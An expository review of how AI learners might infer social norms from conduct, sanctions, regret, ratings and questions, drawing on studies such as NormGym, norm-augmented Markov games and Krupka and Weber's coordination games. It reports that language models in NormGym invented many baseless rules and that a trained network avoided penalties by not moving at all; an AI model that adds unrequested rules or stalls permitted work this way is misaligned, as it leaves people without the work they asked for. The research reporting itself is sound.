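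Avoiding one lawn in case a norm forbids crossing it takes only two extra steps, but a delivery robot that passes 500 lawns a day would walk 1,000 extra steps for rules that may not exist. Caution also assumes that one option is safe, which is false when a norm could either require or forbid the same act. A visitor who doesn't know whether a restaurant's staff expect a tip or would be insulted by one has no safe choice, because either leaving money or leaving none could breach the norm.

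## Using other people's conduct and sanctions

A visitor who doesn't know whether to tip can watch what other customers do and how the staff react when someone doesn't tip. An observer at the lawn can likewise watch other walkers and see what happens to anyone who crosses.

### One cause for everybody

A single walker may go round for a private reason, such as wet socks. When everyone goes round, private reasons seem less likely, because ten people seldom share the same one. This inference assumes that a norm is a single cause acting on everyone in a place, while tastes and quirks are separate causes for each person.

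Suppose that each walker has a 0.9 probability of going round under a norm, and that without one only 30% of walkers have their own reason to do so. Seeing one walker go round then favours the norm by 3 to 1, and seeing ten different walkers do so favours it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Even if two of the ten cross, the evidence still favours the norm by about 134 to 1, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method can't learn a ban that any demonstrator breaks.

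Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct only if the walkers' private reasons are independent. They might all remember the old fence, or have heard the same false rumour about ticks. If there is a 5% chance of such a shared reason, and it would keep people off the grass as reliably as a norm, the ratio for ten walkers drops from 59,000 to about 20. Observing more walkers can't raise it above that, because it averages out only the reasons that differ between them. Observing one kind of expert on more tasks is limited in the same way.

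Comparing communities can help more than watching more people in one community. Norms differ between communities, while a general human bias, such as overweighting the present, should appear in all of them. If people walk around lawns in one town but cross similar lawns in another, a general bias doesn't explain the difference. Habit still might, for example if the lawns in the first town used to be fenced and people there got used to walking around them.

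### Trays and litter

Tan and Ong tested whether ordinary people reason about norms in this way. They recruited 200 Americans online and gave each two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table, unaware that Casey is watching. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. In each story, the onlooker can say nothing or ask the offender to put things right.

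Some participants rated how likely the norm was to exist, and how likely Bailey was to want to return the tray. Others rated how likely Bailey was to return it if there was a norm, if Bailey wanted to, or both. Tan and Ong used these ratings in causal models of norm, desire and action. They applied Bayes' rule to calculate what an observer should conclude from the events, and compared the results with the conclusions of about 50 other participants for each story.

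| Causal model | What drives an action | Correlation, tray | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Norm and desire, and the norm also shapes the desire | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | Norm and desire, independent of each other | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | Desire alone, which the norm shapes | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire only | Desire, with no norm in the model | 0.944 | 0.772 |
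| Norm only | The norm, with no desire in the model | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both stories, seeing the offence lowered participants' belief in the norm, and seeing the onlooker object raised it again. The three models that contain both a norm and a desire reproduced this pattern.

Averaged over the two stories, the fully connected model fits slightly better (0.939) than the joint effect model (0.931) and better than the desire mediation model (0.905). The ratings used as inputs to the models are stronger evidence for the fully connected model. Participants thought a norm changes what people want, which counts against the joint effect model. They also thought a norm changes what people do even when their desires stay the same, which counts against the desire mediation model.

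None of this shows that the participants' conclusions about norms were right. The planner in these models came from the participants, who rated how likely each action was given a norm and a desire. The models also don't represent biases or habits, so if Bailey forgot the tray, they can only treat that as evidence against the norm or against Bailey's wish to return it. Tan and Ong claim only to study lay intuitions. They leave out purely statistical norms, on the grounds that an observer can learn those by watching. The observer at the lawn has already seen the regularity and wants to know whether it is also a standard.

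Many participants were certain of the norm before anyone in the story had acted, which made it hard to measure whether compliance raises belief in a norm. Tan and Ong suggest using less familiar settings in future studies.

### Norm-augmented Markov games

Tan later helped to build artificial agents that learn norms on the same assumption. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act in one environment over time, each with a reward of its own. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, gave each agent in such a game a belief about which norms everyone follows. An agent's reward becomes

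R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · V(ν)

The sum runs over all candidate norms ν. P(ν) is the agent's current belief that the norm exists, C(ν) is how much the agent minds breaking it, and V(ν) is 1 if the agent's conduct breaks it and 0 if not. R covers the agent's own desires, so it corresponds to the task reward T, and the subtracted sum corresponds to the norm reward N. If C(ν) is 4 for the rule against crossing the lawn and the agent is 50% sure the rule exists, the expected penalty for crossing is 2, which makes the two routes equally good.

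The agent updates its belief in a norm whenever it sees another agent act:

new P(ν) ∝ π(a | ν) · old P(ν)

π(a | ν) is the probability that the other agent would take action a if it knew that ν was in force. Oldenburg and Tan calculate this probability in two steps. A planning algorithm works out how valuable each action would be to an agent that respects ν, and the Boltzmann model with β = 1 turns those values into probabilities.

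In the lawn example with c = 4, a walker who knows about the norm goes round with probability 0.88, and a walker without a norm does so with probability 0.12. Oldenburg and Tan gave every candidate norm a starting probability of 5%. From there, the probability of a norm rises to 28% after one walker goes round, 74% after two, and just over 95% after three, which passes the 95% threshold at which their learner starts to obey.

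Three walkers are enough because the learner assumes that each of them is a good planner who respects the norms and knows with certainty what they are. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that real agents may be unsure of the norms, but they assume certainty so that the learner doesn't have to infer what everyone else believes. The learner would be convinced of a norm just as quickly by three walkers who only wanted to keep their socks dry.

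#### What the learner found

The test environment was a simulated orchard beside a river. Agents ate apples, which grew back more slowly as the river got dirtier, so somebody had to clean it. Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations, such as cleaning the river whenever it was more than 30% dirty. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps, without receiving or seeing any sanctions, and had to pick out the norms from 68 candidates.

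The learner acquired most of the norms within those 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions. As it watched, it found more of the real norms but also accepted more false ones. By the end it had found 83% of the active norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, down from 47% a quarter of the way through. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the accepted norms were real.

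Some of the false norms were near-copies of true ones, such as the same cleaning duty with a different threshold for dirt. Others came from the environment. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river below that level, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

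#### When the others plan badly or don't know the norms

One obligation required the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, but the farmer had to chase the cleaner to deliver them and often failed. Since the learner assumed that the farmer planned well, it treated these failures as evidence against the norm, and its average confidence in the norm reached only 0.4. The learner missed a real norm because of a limit on what the farmer could manage, though a bias can also make a learner infer a norm that doesn't exist.

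In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when they lived for 600. Novices had fewer chances to see the obligations followed, because each applied to one role and only one other agent had that role. Oldenburg and Tan suggest a further cause. Agents that were unsure of the norms picked a new set to follow every ten steps, so an agent might set off to clean the river and give up halfway. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the norms would treat this as evidence that there was no duty to clean the river.

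In the final experiment, three learners interacted without any experienced agents. Each learner tried out norms, and the others mistook these trials for knowledge of existing norms. The group ended up agreeing on norms that no learner had started with, which made their mistaken beliefs true. Many of these norms were pointless, such as not moving while facing east.

### A newcomer among strangers

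NormGym, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, adds sanctions. A newcomer enters a small simulated world, such as a café or a bank, with up to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm applies to everybody. Agents can always break it, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent break it.

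The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and records its best guess at every step. Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and start new test episodes, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. A model succeeds in an episode only if it reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

The 50 norms are arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training data. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes in the setting where learning took place.

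| Family of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Nobody leaves by the bottom door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure (11) | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination (16) | The queue bends to the right | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation (11) | Shirt colour decides where you sit | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
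| All 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

The human column reports the best performance on each norm, not the average, so it shows that people can solve these tasks. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people and covered 25 of the norms. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0%, and four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3%.

The models scored this low even though the researchers had removed most of the ambiguity about rewards. The instructions state the task reward (10 for each goal) and the penalty for breaking a norm (20), and explain that a red cross means the agent has violated the social norm. The newcomer therefore knows T, the size of N and the meaning of a sanction, and has to work out only which conduct N penalises.

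A network that Li and colleagues trained by trial and error avoided penalties in a different way, by never moving in about a fifth of the test episodes. Its task score fell to 10.7% with penalties, though it always completed the task without them.

#### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models' guesses improved most after the models broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all after others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had guessed that agents must keep a distance of 6 from anyone in another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule, and none of those moves got a red cross. The model kept its guess until it received a red cross itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

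The design of the test may explain part of this difference. Each model received a written memory of recent steps that listed its own violations but not those of other agents, whose red crosses it could see only in the picture for the current step. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms. Its success rate on new norms of the same family rose from 0% to at most 13.7%, and its guesses still hardly changed after it saw other agents' conduct.

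#### A habit that everyone shares

Li and colleagues' test with an extra, unsanctioned behaviour comes closest of the experiments here to separating a norm from a shared habit. When the norm concerned how to move, all the background agents also left by the same door. When it concerned places or seats, they all alternated between moving for one step and waiting for one step. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes on only two of the eight norms, both of which forbade using a particular door. In one of those cases, it attributed the pauses to queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

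Sanctions can distinguish a norm from a universal habit only if someone breaks the pattern. Every background agent had the extra habit and none departed from it, so a newcomer that only watched could not have told the habit from a second norm that everybody obeyed. To tell them apart, the newcomer had to break the habit itself, by leaving through another door or taking two steps in a row, and see that no red cross appeared.

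The result also calls for caution because the model had already mastered these eight norms. On the full set, the models invented many rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm. The score counts an invented rule as an error only if it stops the model from finishing its task or makes it break the real norm.

#### Copying one agent's quirks

If norms are shared, one agent's quirk should be easier to discount than a habit all the agents have. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often fail to discount such quirks. In the experiment, a model joins two other agents who are discussing difficult exam questions. These agents share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because", and reply "No response." to anyone else.

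In one experiment, individual agents also had habits that nobody enforced. A newcomer copied these habits along with the norm, and systems that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits. Systems designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat fewer of them.

Copying everything makes some sense, because the reply "No response" doesn't reveal what was wrong, and a full copy is sure to include whatever the group requires. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that would use up many of them, like opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and compliance fell steeply in nearly every system, and by more than half in the strongest. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models went on copying, whereas children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside. The word limit may have lowered the scores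 of even a newcomer that copied nothing, so the drop alone doesn't measure how much copying continued.

### What a rebuke assumes about the rebuker

According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a sanction signals what is normative to its target and to everyone else who sees it or hears about it later. A learner can therefore treat a rebuke as evidence about N even when someone else receives it.

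Rebukes are better than detours at distinguishing a norm from a dislike of wet grass. Someone who expects wet socks has a reason to walk around the grass, but little reason to be angry with a stranger who crosses it. If people avoided the grass only because it was damp, they should give the stranger a friendly warning rather than a reprimand. The learner also no longer has to assume that the walker plans well, since a clumsy or forgetful walker can provoke a rebuke as easily as a clever one.

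But rebuking is also conduct, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to the rebuker as much as to the walker. The rebuker might shout to defend a standard, because they dislike this particular walker, or because they want the lawn to themselves. To read the shout as enforcement, the learner has to assume something about the rebuker's motives. In NormGym, the instructions supply that assumption when they explain the red cross.

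In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) studied how people deal with this. They told participants about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone "daxing" and may take away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". In their model, observers assume that the authority weighs its own gain or loss, the harm to the offender, and whether the punishment fits the wrong. Observers then jointly infer how wrong the act is and what motivates the authority.

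The first experiment had 358 participants. When participants knew that the authority cared about justice but knew nothing about the act, punishment raised their rating of its wrongness by about 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no punishment. The effect was about 0.6 points smaller when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. When participants were already sure that the act was harmless, punishment instead made them judge the authority less just. In a second experiment, participants who were unsure about the act learned more about it when the authority punished an ally than when it punished a competitor.

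Seeing more punishments doesn't necessarily make observers agree. In a final experiment, one group initially thought daxing was wrong and another thought it was harmless. Both saw the same authority punish four people harshly. Afterwards, the groups were still 2 points apart in their judgments of daxing, and had also come to differ by about 1.7 points on whether the authority was just. Two learners with different priors about a neighbour who shouts at people on the grass could diverge in the same way, even if both update correctly.

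#### What silence is worth

The absence of a rebuke is harder to interpret because metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce other norms, vary a good deal between societies (*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*).

Suppose that in an outspoken town, 30% of people who cross a lawn get a rebuke when a norm forbids it, and 3% get one when no norm does, from someone who just dislikes it. In a reserved town, the figures are 2% and 0.2%. One rebuke favours a norm by 10 to 1 in both towns. Ten crossings without a rebuke count against a norm by about 26 to 1 in the outspoken town, but by only 1.2 to 1 in the reserved one. A robot that learned the outspoken town's rates and applied them in the reserved town would soon wrongly decide that the reserved town has no norms.

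#### When a habit produces its own rebukes

Shared habits can produce disapproval as well. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* extends its account of the children's protests to people of all ages, suggesting that they tend to be friendlier to someone who behaves as usual than to someone who surprises them. If so, townspeople who walk around the lawns only because a fence used to be there may still frown at the first person to walk across.

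The first frown is therefore weak evidence of a standard that people hold, although enough frowning would turn the habit into a real norm.

### Rules without a purpose

Some rules are firmly enforced but have no visible use. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule *silly* if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, as with many dress codes. A speed limit is an *important* rule in their terms, because other people are safer when a driver obeys it. They stress that a silly rule can mean a great deal to those who follow it.

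The main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A machine that inferred the purpose of arrow-making from this behavior might well keep the straight shafts and omit the smoked feathers.

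Hadfield-Menell and her...

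## Using what people say and how they reach decisions

An observer could ask the walker why they go around the lawn. People also talk about their motives unprompted, and a decision leaves traces in the brain or program that made it. All of this can be evidence about the norm reward N, but each kind requires its own assumption about the demonstrator.

### Regret

Suppose the walker crosses the grass and mutters, "I shouldn't have done that." Armstrong proposed in *Normative assumptions* that a learner should assume that feelings and expressions of regret (the emotion, not the measure of lost value) carry true information about a person's reward. This is a normative assumption because behaviour can't confirm it.

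In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. Without the assumption, they might prefer either gift and just enjoy saying those words. The assumption implies that they prefer the sword, but it leaves their planner undetermined. They could be perfectly rational, or they could be perfectly anti-rational, wanting the sword, wanting to lie about it, and failing to lie.

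Once the assumption is in place, observing more behaviour helps. If the person also works to get the sword, an anti-rational reading requires a planner that succeeds at getting gifts but fails at talking about them. That planner is more complicated, so a preference for simple explanations now counts against the anti-rational reading.

A companion post, also called *Normative assumptions*, separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision. Regretting the decision suggests a fault in the planner. At the lawn, the wording matters a good deal:

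| What the walker did | What the walker says | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | "I shouldn't have, it isn't allowed" | A norm |
| Crossed | "I shouldn't have, my socks are soaked" | A dislike of wet grass |
| Went round | "It was bone dry, I could have cut across" | A bias about the grass |
| Went round | "Why did I do that? The fence went years ago" | A habit |

"I shouldn't have done that", said without further explanation, fits both of the first two rows. It identifies the crossing as an error but doesn't show whether the error was breaking a norm.

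Suppose a walker who respects a norm expresses regret after 60% of crossings, and a walker who doesn't respect it does so after 20%. Regret after a crossing is then three times as likely if the walker respects the norm. But a commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined someone who regrets every choice, and that person's regret is equally likely with or without the norm. The setting matters too. When someone thanks a formal relative for a present, their thanks reveal little about whether they like it. Armstrong concedes that a long list of settings in which regret counts would bring back the complexity that the assumption was meant to remove.

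People's sense of what counts as an error also depends on what they think matters. Armstrong compares three buyers who each offer more because of something other than the goods. The first has heard a high random number, the second has received a compliment from the seller, and the third has received a compliment that will be broadcast to the whole world. He would call the first case a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between.

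### What people expect of each other

We may learn more about the norm from the walker's neighbours than from the walker's own regrets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri's account of social norms distinguishes *empirical expectations* (beliefs about what other people do) from *normative expectations* (beliefs about what other people think one ought to do). Both differ from a *personal normative belief*, which is someone's own view of what people ought to do.

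An observer could therefore ask people in the town how many of their neighbours go round the lawn, how many would think it wrong to cross, and whether they think it wrong themselves. If everyone merely dislikes wet grass, the first number should be high and the second low, whereas a social norm should make both high. If people answer honestly and know what their neighbours think, their answers distinguish the two towns, which no method based on conduct alone can do.

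People sometimes misjudge what others think, which is called pluralistic ignorance. The encyclopedia describes a survey in which every landlord said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A learner that asked only for personal views would have found no norm against letting to unmarried couples, although landlords who wanted to avoid disapproval might still have acted on one. The encyclopedia also cites a study in which people's beliefs about what society demands affected discriminatory behaviour more than their own views did.

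A demonstrator's wrong belief about the neighbours can still be good evidence about N, because the part of N that comes from other people's expectations depends on what the demonstrator believes those expectations are.

### Paying people to agree

When asked about norms, people may give their own opinions or answer in ways that flatter themselves. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, addressed this by paying raters to match each other. The raters read about a person deciding how to divide $10 with an anonymous stranger, and rated each possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the researchers drew one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session, so raters earned nothing for a personal opinion that others didn't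 share.

The 199 raters each saw one of two versions. In the giving version, the decider starts with all $10. In the taking version, both people start with $5 and the decider may give or take. The same final divisions are possible in both versions. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Final division (decider, stranger) | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
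| $10, $0 | Give nothing: −0.80 | Take $5: −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2: −0.44 | Take $3: −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4: 0.14 | Take $1: −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5: 0.87 | Take nothing: 0.93 |

People rated taking as worse than failing to give, even when the stranger ended up with the same amount. Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that more people would split the money equally in the taking version, and that more of the others would keep everything. They then had 106 other people make the decision for real money. Excluding nine who gave away more than half, 37% split equally in the taking version and 17% in the giving version. Of those who kept more than half, 52% kept everything in the taking version and 40% in the giving version.

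To estimate how much people cared, they assumed that an action's value is

β × money + γ × rating

and that people are Boltzmann-rational. (Here β is the weight on money.) The best fit had β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Moving from a rating of −1 to +1 was therefore worth 2γ/β, or $5.66.

These weights can be checked against the two most common choices, splitting equally and keeping everything. In the giving version, an equal split has a value of 4.90 and keeping everything has a value of 5.07, so the model predicts 0.84 equal splits for each person who keeps everything. In the taking version, the values are 5.01 and 4.89, and the predicted ratio is 1.13. In the experiment, 8 people split equally and 16 kept everything in the giving version, a ratio of 0.50. In the taking version, the counts were 18 and 16, a ratio of 1.13. The model is nearly exact for taking but predicts too many equal splits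 for giving. Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to these same choices, so the two predictions they made beforehand are better evidence.

They also collected ratings for an earlier experiment in which the decider could leave quietly with $10, without the stranger ever learning there had been money to share. Raters gave leaving −0.07, compared with −0.82 for staying and keeping the $10. When people could leave, the average amount shared fell by about half. The money alone would give a learner no reason to predict this drop.

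The method rests on two premises that Krupka and Weber state explicitly. People must broadly agree about what is appropriate, and raters must use that agreement to guess each other's answers. Raters could instead coordinate on whatever else stands out, such as how much money the stranger gets.

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the rating task with 751 Americans and found the same difference between giving and taking. Almost half of those doing the matching task failed a question about its rules at the first attempt, and paying people made no significant difference to the ratings. Simply asking raters what they believed was socially appropriate worked at least as well. With that question, the actions that favoured the decider scored about 0.43 lower for taking than for giving, compared with 0.22 in the matching task, and the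 ratings predicted the original 106 choices slightly better. Huffman and colleagues warn that the simpler question may not work as well for contested norms, where an unpaid rater may prefer to give a respectable answer.

A rater's own stake in the game seems to have little effect on their ratings. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (a later paper with the same main title), collected ratings separately from deciders, recipients and disinterested third parties, and found that the ratings were stable across the three groups.

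Ratings give a learner the shape of the norm without using the conduct that the norm is supposed to explain, but they don't show how much a particular walker cares about it. If raters gave crossing −0.8 and going round +0.8, the walker who goes round on 27 mornings in 30 would satisfy β(1.6γ − 2) = 2.2, where β is again the walker's reliability and γ is how much the walker cares about the norm. This is still one equation with two unknowns. Krupka and Weber could estimate the weights on both money and ratings because their deciders had eleven options that differed in both, and because they assumed a planner.

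### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

A robot can also ask the demonstrator questions while it is learning. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at widely varying distances. The teacher may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too focused on the cup to keep it away.

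Their model gives each feature of a path its own reliability:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

φᵢ measures a feature, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the teacher values it, and βᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that value. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the path. If it is near zero, the teacher may be indifferent or merely inattentive, which is the familiar ambiguity between reward and planner, one feature at a time.

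The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, judging the variation against that of simulated teachers who either pursued the feature or ignored it. It then names the feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it, but doesn't ask for reasons. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high βᵢ for the named feature and a low one for the rest. It assumes the opposite for the original demonstrations.

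In simulation, the robot began with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and received up to five more. It recovered the reward better when it asked targeted questions than when it asked about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The table shows the average change in reward on a normalised scale.

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward |
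|---|---|
| Only asked for a demonstration | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The improvement was small and depended on the assumed reliabilities. When the researchers treated all demonstrations as equally reliable, naming the feature produced −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When they assumed the targeted reliabilities in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The question seems to have helped mostly by justifying an assumption about what the teacher was focusing on.

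People can misunderstand even a short question. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to keep a sensible working distance, and others to stay as far away as possible, so their distances varied more after the explanation than without one. All of them had also heard beforehand that the laptop mattered, so the study didn't test whether the question can be used to tell neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot might first ask whether the feature matters at all.

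Choosing what to ask about is a larger problem for norms. In a town where everybody walks around the lawn, the time people spend on grass hardly varies. The robot would treat this as a sign that the demonstrations had covered the grass well, so it would never ask about the grass, whether people avoided it because of a norm or to protect their socks. A robot meant to find norms also has to ask about behavior that hardly varies.

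### Starting from what a language model knows

A robot cannot ask about every feature, so it needs some idea of which ones might matter. Merker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to choose them. They added four irrelevant objects to the simulated table (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) and had the model judge each of the eight features separately. They instructed it to answer 1 only if a typical person would expect that ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 if this was unclear. The robot then considered only the features marked 1, and it still recovered the reward at least as well with its own questions as with random ones.

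This is a sensible way to discard a fork, but it would miss local norms. Suppose one office has a rule that nobody carries drinks past a certain desk. A typical person has never heard of it, so the right answer to the prompt is 0, and the robot will never ask about it. The filter gives the norm a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. If the filter left even a 2% chance, evidence favouring the norm by 10 to 1 would raise it to 17%, which might be enough to justify a question. Language models could not recall the arbitrary norms in NormGym from training and often failed to learn them, which suggests that this concern is warranted.

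A language model's general knowledge of norms comes largely from what people have written, so relying on it requires an assumption about how to interpret that writing. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes a hopeful and a gloomy possibility. In the hopeful one, a designer labels a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias is a bias", and from these the learner understands what a preference is well enough to read psychology papers and novels as information about people's motives.

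In the pessimistic scenario, the labels aren't enough. Some biases closely resemble tastes, and the brain reuses the processes behind disgust for moral judgements about purity. The learner forms categories that match ours on the labelled examples but differ elsewhere. It could infer from a psychology paper only that someone wrote it. Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the examples leave the categories poorly defined. For norms, the differences would matter most in unusual local cases, which a designer is least likely to have labelled.

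### Two programs for Alice

Observing how someone reaches a decision can reveal things that no record of their decisions contains. Alice, the poker player discussed earlier, either wants Bob's money or wants to charm him by losing. Armstrong and Mindermann write out a program for each motive.

Of the 990 pairs of cards that Bob could hold, only one beats Alice's hand, but his confident play suggests that he has it.

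| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if the estimate is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Estimate in this hand | 0.999 | Perhaps 0.2 |
| Move | Call | Call |

Someone who can read the programs would say that one Alice is after money and the other is after Bob.

Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that we could tell what Alice wants from how she plays other hands, without reading the programs, because we already assume that she is put together roughly as we are. If she saw Bob's cards, the money-lover would call when she was winning, and the Alice who wants love would call when she was losing. Without that assumption, the theorem allows for an Alice who wants love but acts like the money-lover in every situation, even though she would seem barely human.

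The theorem covers only a program's outputs. Reading the program itself avoids this limit because two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways, but it requires two other premises.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the reading of Alice's programs relies on names like "chance of winning" meaning what they seem to mean. An engineer could swap all the names and the program would play as before. The quantities in a brain have no names. If an experimenter changed the cards while Bob behaved the same way, and an internal quantity changed too, that would be good evidence that the quantity tracks the cards.

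Opening the program would not show that Alice wants to win. The money program calls when the estimate is high, but that also fits an Alice who wants to lose and always picks the wrong move. To conclude that she wants to win, we also need the assumption, which is easy to accept, that the part of the mechanism that selects an action pursues what it scores highly.

Armstrong suggests looking for the mental models in which people label actions or outcomes as better or worse, and treating those labels as the raw material of preferences. A commenter objected that people also model other people, including their likes and dislikes. This difficulty is close to the central problem for norms. When the walker imagines the owner's annoyance at footprints, the label "bad" belongs to the imagined owner. Whether it also belongs to the walker's own reward depends on whether the walker cares, which an investigator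 would have to find out separately. The same commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods couldn't do this within ten years.

### Speech is behaviour too

Regret, ratings and answers all face a serious objection. Saying something is an action, so what a person would say in every situation is part of their policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore applies to the person's words as well as their steps. A planner that ignores the reward could return "goes round the lawn, and says it is out of respect for the owner" as easily as the route alone. Armstrong makes this point himself, comparing such words to a dishonest politician's speech, which nobody should take literally.

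*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three ways to learn the models people use when they judge a situation: direct access, signs of regret or surprise, and statements that the learner treats as roughly true. Only direct access can distinguish two people who would do and say exactly the same things. To use the other two, the learner has to assume that people are sincere, at least in some circumstances, and that they know their own motives.

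Asking people whether they are sincere doesn't establish that they are, because their answers could also be insincere. If other people label the lies, their own biases affect how they judge the speakers' biases.

Self-knowledge is less reliable than it might seem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. In an experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned afterwards. Many gave reasons for the choice they hadn't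 made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had.

In a similar study of moral opinions, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two statements on questionnaires that 160 people had just filled in. 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and some argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

These results mean that a fluent reason is weak evidence that the speaker acted on it. A walker who says "it's only polite to keep off" may be inventing an explanation for a habit. The results don't rule out that people know something about their motives.

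The premise can be made explicit. Let r be the probability that the walker's answer to "do you go round because of a rule?" reports the real motive, and suppose that otherwise the walker says yes or no at random. A yes then favours a norm by

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

At r = 0.8 this ratio is 9 to 1, and at r = 0.2 it is 1.5 to 1. If everyone says yes out of politeness, the answer provides no evidence. A researcher could estimate r from questions whose answers are already known, but would then have to assume that the walker is as reliable about norms as about those questions.

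What people say and what they do may also help correct each other. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's 2020 essay, suggested treating what people do and what they approve of as two records with different biases. For example, people tend to discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences. If most tenants say in April that planting a vegetable bed is worthwhile, but only 27 in 100 plant one, the gap is some evidence of impatience rather than a norm against planting, but it doesn't show which record to trust. Someone who praises a rule and often breaks it may be weak-willed, or may not care about the rule and praise it only to look respectable.

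Testimony adds most when explanations would take a long time to distinguish by observing conduct. Changing the detour and obtaining the owner's permission left respect for the owner's rule and deference to the last speaker equally likely. An observer can ask the walker, "Would you keep off a stranger's lawn if nobody had told you to?" With r = 0.8, one answer changes the odds by a factor of 9, without the observer having to test the walker on another lawn.
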